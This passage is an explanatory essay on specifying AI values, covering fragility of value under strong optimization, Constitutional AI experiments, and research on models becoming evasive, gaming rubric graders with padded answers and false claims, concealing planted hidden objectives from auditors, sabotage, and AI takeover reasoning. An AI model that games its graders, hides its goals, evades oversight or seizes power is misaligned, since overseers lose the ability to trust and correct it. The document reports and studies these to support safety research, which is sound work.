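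The loss also depends on how sharply true value falls near the best outcome. Suppose value falls by k × d² when an AI's preferred outcome is a distance d from the best one. With d = 0.1, the loss is 0.001 if k is 0.1, and 1 if k is 100. An AI would do little harm if the outcomes within its reach differed only in ways people hardly care about. But this formula works only near the best outcome, and strong optimization may lead to outcomes much further away.

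Grace's example is good evidence that machines can learn complex concepts without a hand-written definition. It is weaker evidence that those concepts would stay accurate under maximization, since a system that generates ordinary faces does not have to find the most face-like object in the universe. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction with pictures of cats. Recognizing a cat in an unusual photograph probably requires a less accurate concept than creating the most cat-like image possible.

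Asking a current image model for a maximally cat-like picture gives reasonable results. Carlsmith thinks a better test might be to search directly for the input that a classifier rates most likely to be a cat. Asking may not reveal that input, just as people don't necessarily know which food would taste best to them. It isn't clear what the same search would find if someone could run it on a human brain.

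### What extreme optimization takes for granted

Several assumptions make the fragility claim more plausible than it would otherwise be. Carlsmith draws attention to these:

- The AI optimizes extremely hard.
- It values resources linearly, so twice as many are worth twice as much to it.
- It cares only about outcomes, and has no objection to particular kinds of action.
- It cares about every place and time, however distant.
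- Its behaviour fits a single, consistent utility function.
- No other agent limits what it can do.

A paperclip maximizer satisfies all of them, which is one reason to be careful about using it as an example. Another is that paperclips are very far from human values. An AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly odd concepts of all three, would probably behave well over a much wider range of situations. Mild optimization is enough to make paperclips and human flourishing diverge, but it probably takes a much wider search to make two similar concepts of honesty diverge.

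Whether an AI values resources linearly affects whether it would be content with a share of the world. Suppose people offer an AI 1% of all resources, and a failed attempt to seize the rest would leave it with nothing. If it values resources linearly, an attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1%. If the first 1% of resources provides 99% of the value it could get, the chance of success has to be above 99%. But as Carlsmith notes, an AI that could take over with near certainty might still do so for the last 1% of value.

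Carlsmith is less sure that having several powerful AIs would help. If they divided the world between them, one might fill its share with paperclips and another with staples, and people would gain nothing from the variety. He hasn't seen a strong argument that a balance of power would produce a better outcome, though many people expect it to.

Some values avoid this problem. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering would not object much to a universe of paperclips in which nothing suffered. An AI could also be "nice", meaning that it cares somewhat about how things go by others' standards. But Carlsmith sympathizes with the worry that niceness, too, would have to be almost exactly right if an AI optimized hard for it.

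### Whether AI motivations have to be human-like

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives, and that powerful AIs with such drives would be disastrous. Carlsmith finds the first claim plausible and accepts part of the second. He is willing to assume that if an AI has long-term goals that aren't exactly right and pursues them extremely hard, the result would be roughly worthless to people.

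He rejects the idea that developers need to build such an AI. An AI that people trust to run the future without correction, which Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign", would need nearly perfect values. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power might be safe with imperfect ones, because its safety would depend mostly on which actions it rejects. It wouldn't have to share people's view of the ideal future.

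Carlsmith illustrates this with two hypothetical AIs. The first refrains from taking power partly because it is committed to honesty. The second is instead committed to "schmonesty", which led to honest behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some unusual cases. The second AI might still never take over the world, because it could make the same choice as the first in every dangerous situation it actually meets. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about odd hypothetical cases but both refuse to commit fraud.

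Honesty works here as a filter. The AI rejects dishonest plans and chooses among the rest on other grounds, so it never searches for the most honest action. An honest agent also doesn't try to minimize the total number of lies. It may refuse to lie now even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. Even if an AI did look for the most "schmonest" action, that action might be strange without involving a grab for power.

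However, a filter protects only against the plans it blocks. An AI that pursues a long-term goal and refuses to lie may look for a harmful plan that involves no lying, much as the Outcome Pump threw the mother clear in another way. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that training would probably leave such rules as a thin layer over a system that mainly aims at outcomes. Making the prohibition absolute might not help, because an AI that refused even a tiny risk of breaking a rule could become too cautious to be useful.

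Carlsmith thinks these problems are real but different from the fragility of value. He knows of some arguments, mostly underdeveloped, that a slightly wrong utility function leads to a worthless future, but he has seen no comparable argument that slightly wrong rules of conduct usually lead to a catastrophic grab for power. Writing in November 2025, he took some comfort from how well the good behaviour of models at the time carried over to new situations, but he still regarded reliance on strange motivations as extremely dangerous.

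When comparing simple and complex specifications, it is useful to distinguish between a concept that an AI maximizes and one that limits what it may do. The same imperfect concept is safer as a limit, but only while the AI has few dangerous options or its other goals are weak enough for the limit to hold.

### Whether the right values might be simple

Most arguments for fragility assume that human values are complex. If human values are simple, a designer might be able to write them down exactly. Contributors to one online debate disagreed about whether this is possible.

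One contributor assumed by default that human values are complex. Human brains contain an enormous amount of accidental detail, and only a tiny fraction of possible values are simple, so it would be surprising if everything a person cares about had a short summary. On this view, expecting values to be simple is like expecting all the air in a room to gather in one corner and form a grid.

The other side replied that much of the detail may be irrelevant to what people value. Some people with Tourette's syndrome curse involuntarily, and some become addicted to gambling more easily than others, but a description of a good future doesn't need to include either fact. On reflection, people might discard much more of the detail. Another participant asked why anyone should assume simplicity is rare when much of mathematics is simple.

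The debate also cast doubt on the idea that small tasks are easier to specify than whole moralities. Suppose someone wants an AI to make a cheeseburger without harming the neighbours or their dog. Explaining everything the AI must leave alone could require a lot of information about people. One contributor suggested that stating what he really wants might take less information than specifying how to solve one particular problem while leaving the rest of the world unchanged. As a crude shortcut for the cheeseburger task, he proposed penalizing the AI for anything of consequence, other than a cheeseburger, that crosses a geographical boundary.

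Yudkowsky argued that a safe wish must contain a person's entire morality, but such a wish could still be short if that morality is short.

Neither side proved its case. The amount of information in a brain is good evidence that human behaviour is complex, but weaker evidence that what people would endorse after reflection is complex. Even if values are simple, a designer still needs to know which simple values to use. One fallback is to treat the complex parts of value as minor, so that a simple target would still capture a useful share of the total. That works if total value is close to an average of its parts, but it fails if value is a product and any omitted part is an essential factor.

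### Moral theories as targets for a maximizer

Hedonism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, is among the simplest value specifications. In an essay from his series on otherness and control, Carlsmith describes how a powerful hedonistic maximizer would turn all available matter into "hedonium", a hypothetical material that produces pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human bodies are unlikely to be the most efficient arrangement for this, so it would replace people too.

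Suppose a minimal circuit could generate as much pleasure as a human life while using a millionth of the energy. The energy that keeps one person alive could then produce a million lifetimes' worth of pleasure. If hedonism is exactly right, a universe filled with such circuits is the best possible outcome, and maximizing the simple target, pleasure, loses nothing of value.

Preference satisfaction, the view that what matters is whether beings get what they want, seems to leave more room for people. Minimal pleasure circuits would be worth little on this view unless they wanted something. But Carlsmith thinks a pure version has problems. If merely possible people count, a maximizer could create vast numbers of beings with easily satisfied wants. If enough beings wanted paperclips, making paperclips would become the best use of resources. And a sadist's wish to hurt somebody would count in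 favour of hurting them.

Objective-list theories, such as Frankena's, hold that several things are good in themselves, perhaps including knowledge, friendship and pleasure. They are more complex because they need a list, a weight for each item and a rule for combining them. But a longer specification doesn't guarantee a varied future. If the items add up and none has diminishing returns, a maximizer puts all its energy into whichever item gives the most value per unit of energy. That could easily be pleasure circuits again, even if pleasure has only a tenth of the weight.

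If the total value of ten items is instead the product of their amounts, the best plan spends a tenth of the resources on each. A universe of pleasure circuits would then be worth zero, because it would contain no knowledge or friendship. Multiplying favors variety, but it also means that leaving one item out of the specification loses all the value.

A simple target leaves less room for mistakes, but it includes no other values that could limit the loss if there is one. A designer who wants an AI to maximize pleasure has to define pleasure. If the AI identifies it by a pattern of electrical activity, and the circuit that produces that pattern with the fewest resources feels nothing, the AI will fill the universe with circuits that even a hedonist would consider worthless.

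Suppose a designer has a 90% chance of getting each component of value right, independently of the others, and that a strong optimizer reduces every wrong component to zero. The designer's prospects depend on what the true values are like:

| True values | Chance of losing nothing | Chance of losing everything | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Average of ten | 35% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.90 |
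| Product of ten | 35% | 65% | 0.35 |

The designer is most likely to lose nothing if the true values are simple. If they are an average of ten components, the expected value is the same as in the simple case, but there is almost no risk of total loss because each mistake removes only a tenth of the value. A product of ten components is the worst of the three. Using a one-component target when the true values have ten is worse still. Even if that component is exactly right, the result is worth 0.1 if value is an average and nothing if it is a product.

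Spreading resources across several theories would reduce the risk. Suppose ten theories are equally likely to be true, and the best outcome under each is worthless under the others. Backing one theory gives a 10% chance of achieving all the possible value. If value is linear in resources, splitting them equally guarantees 10% of the possible value, so the expected value is the same. If value grows with the square root of resources, the split guarantees about 32%, while the expected value of backing one theory is still 10%.

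People already live with neighbours whose values they don't share, and usually lose little by it. Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding group who spend all their spare money on paperclips and store them in their garages. A liberal society would leave them alone because what they do with their own property is their own business. A hedonistic maximizer would interfere, because it ranks states of the whole world, including what people do with their property. Designers could add a rule that the maximizer must leave other people's bodies and property alone. That would greatly reduce the damage if hedonism is wrong, but it would make the specification longer and, if hedonism is right, give up most of the value.

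## Do detailed written instructions hold up better than one general principle?

A designer who adds rules about people's bodies and property to a hedonistic maximizer has started to write a list. Developers of language models also have to choose between a list and a single aim. They can now write either in ordinary English, because a second model can use the text to judge answers. A longer text settles more questions in advance, but each extra line could contain a mistake.

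### One principle against a list of twenty

Constitutional AI, a method from the AI developer Anthropic, trains a model using a set of written principles called a "constitution". Training works as in the summarization experiment, except that a second model replaces the human labelers. This second model reads a principle and picks the better of two answers.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether one principle could replace a list. The list had 20 principles, four for each of five traits they wanted to discourage in models: stated desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and an identity of their own, and a tendency to seek risk. The single principle was roughly "do what's best for humanity", worded nine ways. One wording was a question about which answer someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. The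 largest models tested had 175 billion parameters and are now several generations old.

In the cleanest comparison, Kundu and colleagues trained a reward model on each constitution using the same questions and the same pairs of answers, so only the principles differed. They then gave each model about 1,000 test questions on each of nine related traits and checked how often it scored the harmless answer above the risky one. The model trained on the list of principles did slightly better on average, though the two were nearly equal on some traits. The model trained on the short constitution did poorly on statements about self-identity, where it scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity.

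The short constitution beat the list at recognizing ordinary harmful answers, such as toxic replies or unethical advice, on 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which was less harmful. A version trained on a wider range of questions also beat a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The list probably lost because its 20 principles covered only five traits and left out toxicity. The experiment therefore compares a broad principle with a narrow list, and a long list as broad as the principle might have won both tests.

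Kundu and colleagues also trained three assistants from the same starting point for 500 steps of reinforcement learning, each with a different reward model. The first reward model combined a conventional list of principles about harm with human judgments of helpfulness, the second combined the short constitution with the same kind of helpfulness data, and the third used the short constitution alone. Crowdworkers found the second assistant as helpful as the first and nearly as harmless. Its answers to 65 questions that an earlier model had repeatedly answered badly also expressed much less interest in power and survival, though the researchers do not assume that the models wanted anything.

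The assistant trained on the short constitution alone was at its best after about 250 steps and then became evasive. Its principles were about what was good for humanity and did not mention answering the question. Crowdworkers had instructions to penalize evasion when both answers were harmless, so its harmlessness score eventually fell. The same assistant was the least harmful of the three on an automatic 0-to-4 rating of harm, which did not penalize evasion. A general principle can therefore omit something people care about, much as a formula can, and a measure with the same omission will not detect the resulting failure.

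### Where a short principle gets its content

Nine wordings of one idea cannot specify what is good for humanity in every conversation. As with any short principle, the model fills in the details from its training data.

Both assistants trained on the short constitution filled some of its gaps with neutrality, which many people would approve of but nobody had specified. When asked whether they would say that their country should welcome immigrants, both declined to take a side, and the one trained with helpfulness data added that people, not technology, should decide such matters. None of the nine principles mentions politics or immigration. Across more than 100 sets of questions about personality, ethics, religion and politics, both assistants mostly answered "No" whichever way the question was worded, because they were declining to express a preference.

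Kundu and colleagues see a potentially huge problem in leaving a model to interpret a general principle. The model's interpretation depends on its training data and will probably vary with language, culture and period. They also warn that an assistant trained on such a principle could seem reliably harmless and still fail in unpredictable ways. They conclude that general principles may remove the need for a long list of harms, while specific ones give finer control over particular kinds of harm.

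The short constitution worked well for spotting the unwanted traits only with a reward model of 175 billion parameters. It did much worse with the next size down, 52 billion. This fits the idea that the principle relies on a capable model to supply its content, but the evidence is weak because the list of 20 principles also worked much better at the largest size.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tests this dependence more directly. The team put constitutions of many lengths in the prompt of a model that controls a robot, then had the model judge whether instructions were undesirable. In one case, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and a constitution of 384 rules lets the model cite the rule about fire hazards. The team built the test from altered photographs, hospital injury reports and ethical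 dilemmas, and people labeled 1,140 of its validation examples.

Sermanet and colleagues got their best result, 84.3% agreement with the desired labels, with a constitution that a model had generated from examples of dangerous situations. It did better than a constitution written by people or no constitution at all. They also report that very short constitutions rely more on the underlying model being well-intentioned, while long, prescriptive ones held up better when that model was adversarial or compromised. Detail therefore seems most useful when the model interpreting the constitution can't be trusted.

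Specific rules also had drawbacks. When the team used an automatic process to amend rules that were too crude, one generated constitution's score rose from 68.7% to 80.6%. The amendments tended to make the rules more general. Correcting specific rules may therefore be an easier way to reach a good general rule than writing one from scratch, although other changes to the wording could also explain the gain.

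The kind of principle matters as well as the number. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou et al., 2025) compared principles drawn from AI research and psychology. Principles that described good behavior matched human preferences better than those that prohibited something or described a character trait, but after training, models followed the prohibitions better than the positive principles. The principles that best describe what people want may therefore not be the ones that training instills most reliably.

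### Winning by the rubric and losing overall

The constitution studies used less optimization than the rubric studies. The robot experiments put a text in a prompt and did not train the model against it. Kundu and colleagues mostly tested reward models on fixed answers, and their reinforcement learning was fairly brief. The rubric studies trained a model against written criteria long enough to see whether quality stopped improving or fell. A constitution that did well in the first group of studies might therefore fail under the longer training used in the second. Training step counts aren't directly comparable either, because the models and training settings differ.

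A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, each with a weight. A grading model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last gets 0.7. Unlike a reward model's single score, the marks on each criterion show people why an answer did well.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways that training against a rubric can fail. The grader can mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or it can grade correctly against a rubric that omits something important. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. One set of runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed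 with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria.

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The team measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the grader that all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong grader. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316.

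Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak grader made about seven times as many. They accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited claims the answer had only implied, or accepted a match on the general topic instead of the exact point. The pattern was the same when the policy was a larger model, with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

A better grader did not fix the rubric itself. On the medical questions, judges who applied the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original on 85.8% of questions. When the same three judging models compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

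| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These rubrics were already detailed, averaging about 26 criteria per question. But 90.2% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other unwanted content. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria and contained more false claims.

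A model graded against a list of criteria can raise its reward by padding its answer, even when the padding includes false claims. Suppose each extra paragraph has a one in four chance of meeting another criterion worth 4% of the reward, and a one in four chance of containing a false claim. Ten extra paragraphs then gain 10% on average. If a single criterion worth 4% prohibits false claims, the model loses at most 4%, however many it makes. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or waste the reader's time.

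Even in the comparison without a rubric, the judges' prompt listed five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and instructed them to prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. This may have made the trained model look worse than it would to an ordinary reader. The judges were also AI models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training configuration only once. The direction of the result is believable, but the size of the loss clearly depends on the questions, since the trained model's overall rating fell by just 0.24 points on HealthBench.

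The team also found a way to tell when to stop training without using the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the model without the rubric. This difference shrank as the panel's score rose, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's peak. A later rise in the difference is a useful warning that the model is fooling the grader. But the panel's score was itself based on the rubric, so the method is unlikely to reveal anything the rubric omits.

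### Planting a flaw in the grader

Real graders have many biases, which makes it hard to identify the one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL with a known, planted bias. One grader scores each answer against a rubric. Another checks for a chosen feature, which earns the answer a bonus of 0.5. The feature can be certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. Researchers can track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

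A model with 4 billion parameters was trained on two sets of questions, one on following instructions and one on health. In each run, one planted feature earned a bonus, and the model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. It began using blessing phrases on the health questions at about step 68 but didn't exploit self-praise on the instruction questions until step 478.

A planted feature tended to spread sooner if it already appeared in good answers. During the first 60 steps, the odds that an answer contained self-praise were about half as high for good answers as for bad ones, so training for good answers did little to encourage it. The blessing phrases were about equally common in good and bad answers. This suggests that the most dangerous flaws may be hard to distinguish from good work at first. Once the model found a flaw, the speed at which it exploited that flaw depended more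 on how easy it was to produce.

Exploiting the bonus reduced the model's real ability. On the health test, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. It scored 44.4 with a bonus for particular words and only 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise, well below where it started. The rubrics were the same in every case and all their criteria still counted, but the model had found an easier way to raise its reward. A single flaw in the scoring was therefore enough to undo the benefit of the written criteria.

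These failures are easier to see over time than in a single answer. Monitors that read the model's outputs one step at a time missed three of the six cases. An AI agent that compared answers from different stages of training found all six, and its estimates of when the exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps. CHERRL did not test any way to prevent the exploitation. Its planted bonuses are also probably simpler than a real grader's biases.

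### Varying and repairing the criteria

If a model games a rubric because the same criteria reward it at every step, changing the criteria might help. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They removed the same criteria for all answers to a given question to keep the comparison fair. They used a cheap grader to train models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and a stronger judge to check them on separate questions.

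Without dropout, the largest medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap grader's score kept rising to 72%. The table compares the best score from the stronger judge with the average over steps 400 to 600, again for the largest models:

| Criteria removed | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
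| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made the late decline smaller but changed the best scores very little, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain almost nothing from it. It would reduce the losses from training for too long, though they would still be large on the science questions. The difference persisted when the team trained the models for two passes through the data.

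The likely reason is that a shortcut often satisfies only one criterion. Suppose one answer beats its rivals only on a criterion about tidy organization, and another beats them on ten criteria about substance. If half the criteria are removed at random, the tidy answer loses its whole advantage half the time, while the other answer usually keeps about half of its advantage. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

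Repeated criteria weaken the effect of random removal. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it improved the results further in both subjects and at all three model sizes. However, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late medical score than dropping none. Giving more weight to whichever criteria best separated the current answers lowered the late medical score to 27.0%, perhaps because it put more pressure on the criteria that the model was learning to game.

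Because the stronger judge in these experiments also used rubrics, the results are good evidence that dropout reduces some shortcuts but weak evidence that it protects qualities the rubrics leave out. Each setting had only one training run.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, tried to find a rubric's omissions before training began. An AI attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, if a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks. Another model then revises the rubric to catch the defect, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds.

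Accuracy at picking the better of two answers averaged 77.1% across nine tests with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% with the originals. On one set of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an actual bad answer. When the team trained three models against different rubrics, the repaired ones gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. AI models confirmed the defects and judged the final answers, so the method could miss a mistake that they all share.

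None of these experiments added criteria while keeping everything else the same. Varying the criteria reduced the damage from long training, and repairing them made the rubrics better at distinguishing good answers from bad. The medical rubrics with 26 criteria still rewarded worse answers, so a long list isn't enough. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that more criteria against errors and padding might help, but they haven't tested this.

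### Why developers combine explained values with fixed rules

Developers also publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. These are much longer than the short constitution of 2023 and contain more than lists of criteria. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude mostly explains values for the model to apply with judgment, then adds a small number of "hard constraints" that Claude must never break, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons capable of mass casualties.

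Anthropic relies on judgment because rules can't anticipate every situation and can do harm when followed rigidly. It also worries about what a model learns from following a rule where it makes little sense. For example, if developers train a model to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when that doesn't help, the model might learn that protecting itself matters more than meeting the person's needs, and apply that lesson in other situations.

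Fixed rules also make behavior more predictable and violations easier to spot, and it is harder to argue a model out of them. Anthropic therefore reserves them mainly for where a mistake would have severe consequences or where the model's judgment may not be reliable enough.

The hard constraints work as filters, like honesty in Carlsmith's example. Claude must not help with a biological attack, but the constraint does not require it to prevent such attacks by any means available. Claude can always satisfy all the constraints at once by refusing, although refusing can still hurt the person who needed help.

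OpenAI's Model Spec sets more explicit priorities, ranking instructions from OpenAI first, then those from developers who build products with its models, then those from users. Some rules are fixed, and many are defaults that developers or users can change. The document also treats the good of humanity very differently from the 2023 experiment. A model may consider that aim when interpreting its instructions but should not act directly to benefit humanity unless asked, partly to keep people in charge and avoid paternalism.

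These are reasons for a design, but they don't show that it withstands strong optimization. The 2023 results give them some support, since general and specific principles each did better at something. The rubric results point to a remaining risk, which is that a grader still has to turn any such document into a training reward, and a model can exploit that grader however well written the document is.

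Longer documents can also contradict themselves. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values. The 12 leading models they tested disagreed substantially in more than 70,000 of them. When OpenAI's models disagreed with one another, they were much more likely to break the Model Spec they were all supposed to follow. Some cases exposed principles that conflict directly, and others exposed wording open to several reasonable interpretations.

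The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of principles. Ten principles form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 50 form 1,225. Ranking the principles settles many of these conflicts in advance, but only if the model can tell which principles apply. When two principles rank equally, the model has to use its own judgment, much as it does with a single general principle.

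## Can complex learned values be checked, and do they stay the same?

How a model weighs conflicting principles depends on the values it learned in training. A developer who relies on those values needs a way to check them and a reason to think they will stay the same after further training or a long task.

### Why nobody can read values from a network's weights

Unlike a formula such as ROUGE, a trained network contains no readable statement of what it aims at. Its behaviour comes from the combined effect of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A single weight usually contributes to many unrelated behaviours, so it is very unlikely that any one weight simply stands for honesty. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion weights, which would take about 2,200 years to read at one per second.

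Researchers can instead put a model in many situations and watch what it does. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) automates this with AI agents that play out test scenarios. Starting from 111 short instructions, it drew deception, attempts to undermine oversight, help with misuse and other bad behaviour from 14 leading models.

Tests of a model's behavior are better at revealing a bad value than at ruling one out. If a model misbehaves in one out of 10,000 situations, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it.

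Researchers can also analyse the activity inside a network as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder splits this activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. An activation oracle is a second model that describes the activity in words. In steering, researchers add a pattern to the activity, such as one associated with honest answers, and see how the replies change. These methods recover only fragments of information. An investigator may learn that a topic like regulation is active, but still has to work out what the model is aiming at.

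### Searching for planted goals

To measure how well such methods work, researchers plant a goal in a model and ask someone else to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores answers, and trained the model to conceal it. Four teams of people who didn't know the objective searched for it with auditing tools, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

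Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. They trained each model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For this they used either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalized confessions.

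The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The investigator made 16 attempts for each combination of target and tools.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
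| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and mass prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and mass sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and mass text completion | 58.0% |

The three best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts. Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's reply, sampling user messages makes the target write the user's side of the conversation, and text completion drops the conversation format. Steering towards honesty did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

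Tools that look inside the network helped on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made the investigator slightly worse on models with the stronger training. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

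Internal evidence can also be hard to interpret. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Each of the 14 planted behaviours can be stated in one sentence, so a goal can be simple and still be very hard to find inside a network. How often the goal affects ordinary behaviour seems to matter more than how long it takes to state. Using chat alone, the investigator reliably found flattery and self-promotion, which appear in everyday replies, but rarely found that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, because few conversations would trigger that behaviour. When a tool made the models write user messages, they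 invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

A short objective is easy to check only while it is written text. Complex values should be harder to check completely, since finding one flaw doesn't rule out others. If an audit had a 58% chance of finding each of ten independent flaws, it would find all ten only about once in 230 tries. *AuditBench* planted one behaviour per model, so it did not test whether an audit can find every flaw in a model that has several.

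The success rates may also be a poor guide to real audits. Narrow training can leave traces that make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that emerged naturally, but a more capable investigator might do much better than Haiku. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports other tests, in which an automated agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test with three sabotaging models and two benign ones. A researcher working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours, but the agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. This was a fairly easy case because none of the saboteurs had been trained in concealment.

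### How expressed values change during training

Further training can make an audit of a model's values out of date. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how the values expressed by models with 3 to 8 billion parameters changed during training. At regular points, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. The researchers call the change in the average of one of these probabilities its drift magnitude, so a rise in the average probability of a neutral answer from 0.3 to 0.5 is a drift of 0.2.

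Most of the drift came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. On immigration, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model became much more neutral (a drift of 0.38) after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot. The drift came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic examples, neutral answers hardly changed and supportive ones rose by 0.15. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to instil political views, but 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

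The next stage of training used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, which seems a little too strong, since one method increased support on climate change by 0.27. But most shifts were smaller, probably because the two answers in a pair usually took similar stances and differed more in style.

To test this explanation, the team generated a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one side. When the preferred side was support for immigration, the result depended heavily on the training method:

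| Training method | Drift towards support |
|---|---|
| PPO, which penalizes divergence from the earlier model | 0.00 |
| SIMPO, which stops pushing once the preferred answer is likelier by a set margin | 0.15 |
| DPO, which trains directly on the pairs relative to the earlier model | 0.53 |

The same judgments therefore produced different values, and a developer who checked only the judgments could not have predicted which values would result. These were small models, and a stance on immigration is not a goal that a model pursues. But the results show that training data can shift a model's values even when nobody chose the data for the values it expresses. An extreme case is emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples in one narrow area leads to bad behaviour in many others.

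### How goals shift during long tasks

A system can also change what it pursues while its weights stay fixed. A language model's next action depends on its context, which includes its instructions and everything that has happened in the task so far. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report* with a simulated investment fund. They instructed an agent either to maximize profit or to minimize emissions, then sent it news and emails that favoured the opposite goal.

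The drift score measured how far the share of available money that an agent invested as instructed fell under pressure. An agent that invested 80% as instructed in an undisturbed run and 60% under pressure scored 0.2. Four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with a plain statement of the profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal. Telling the agents that their assigned goal was their only one reduced the drift considerably.

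In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal almost perfectly, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents were more likely to keep old investments they should have sold than to make new ones that broke their instructions.

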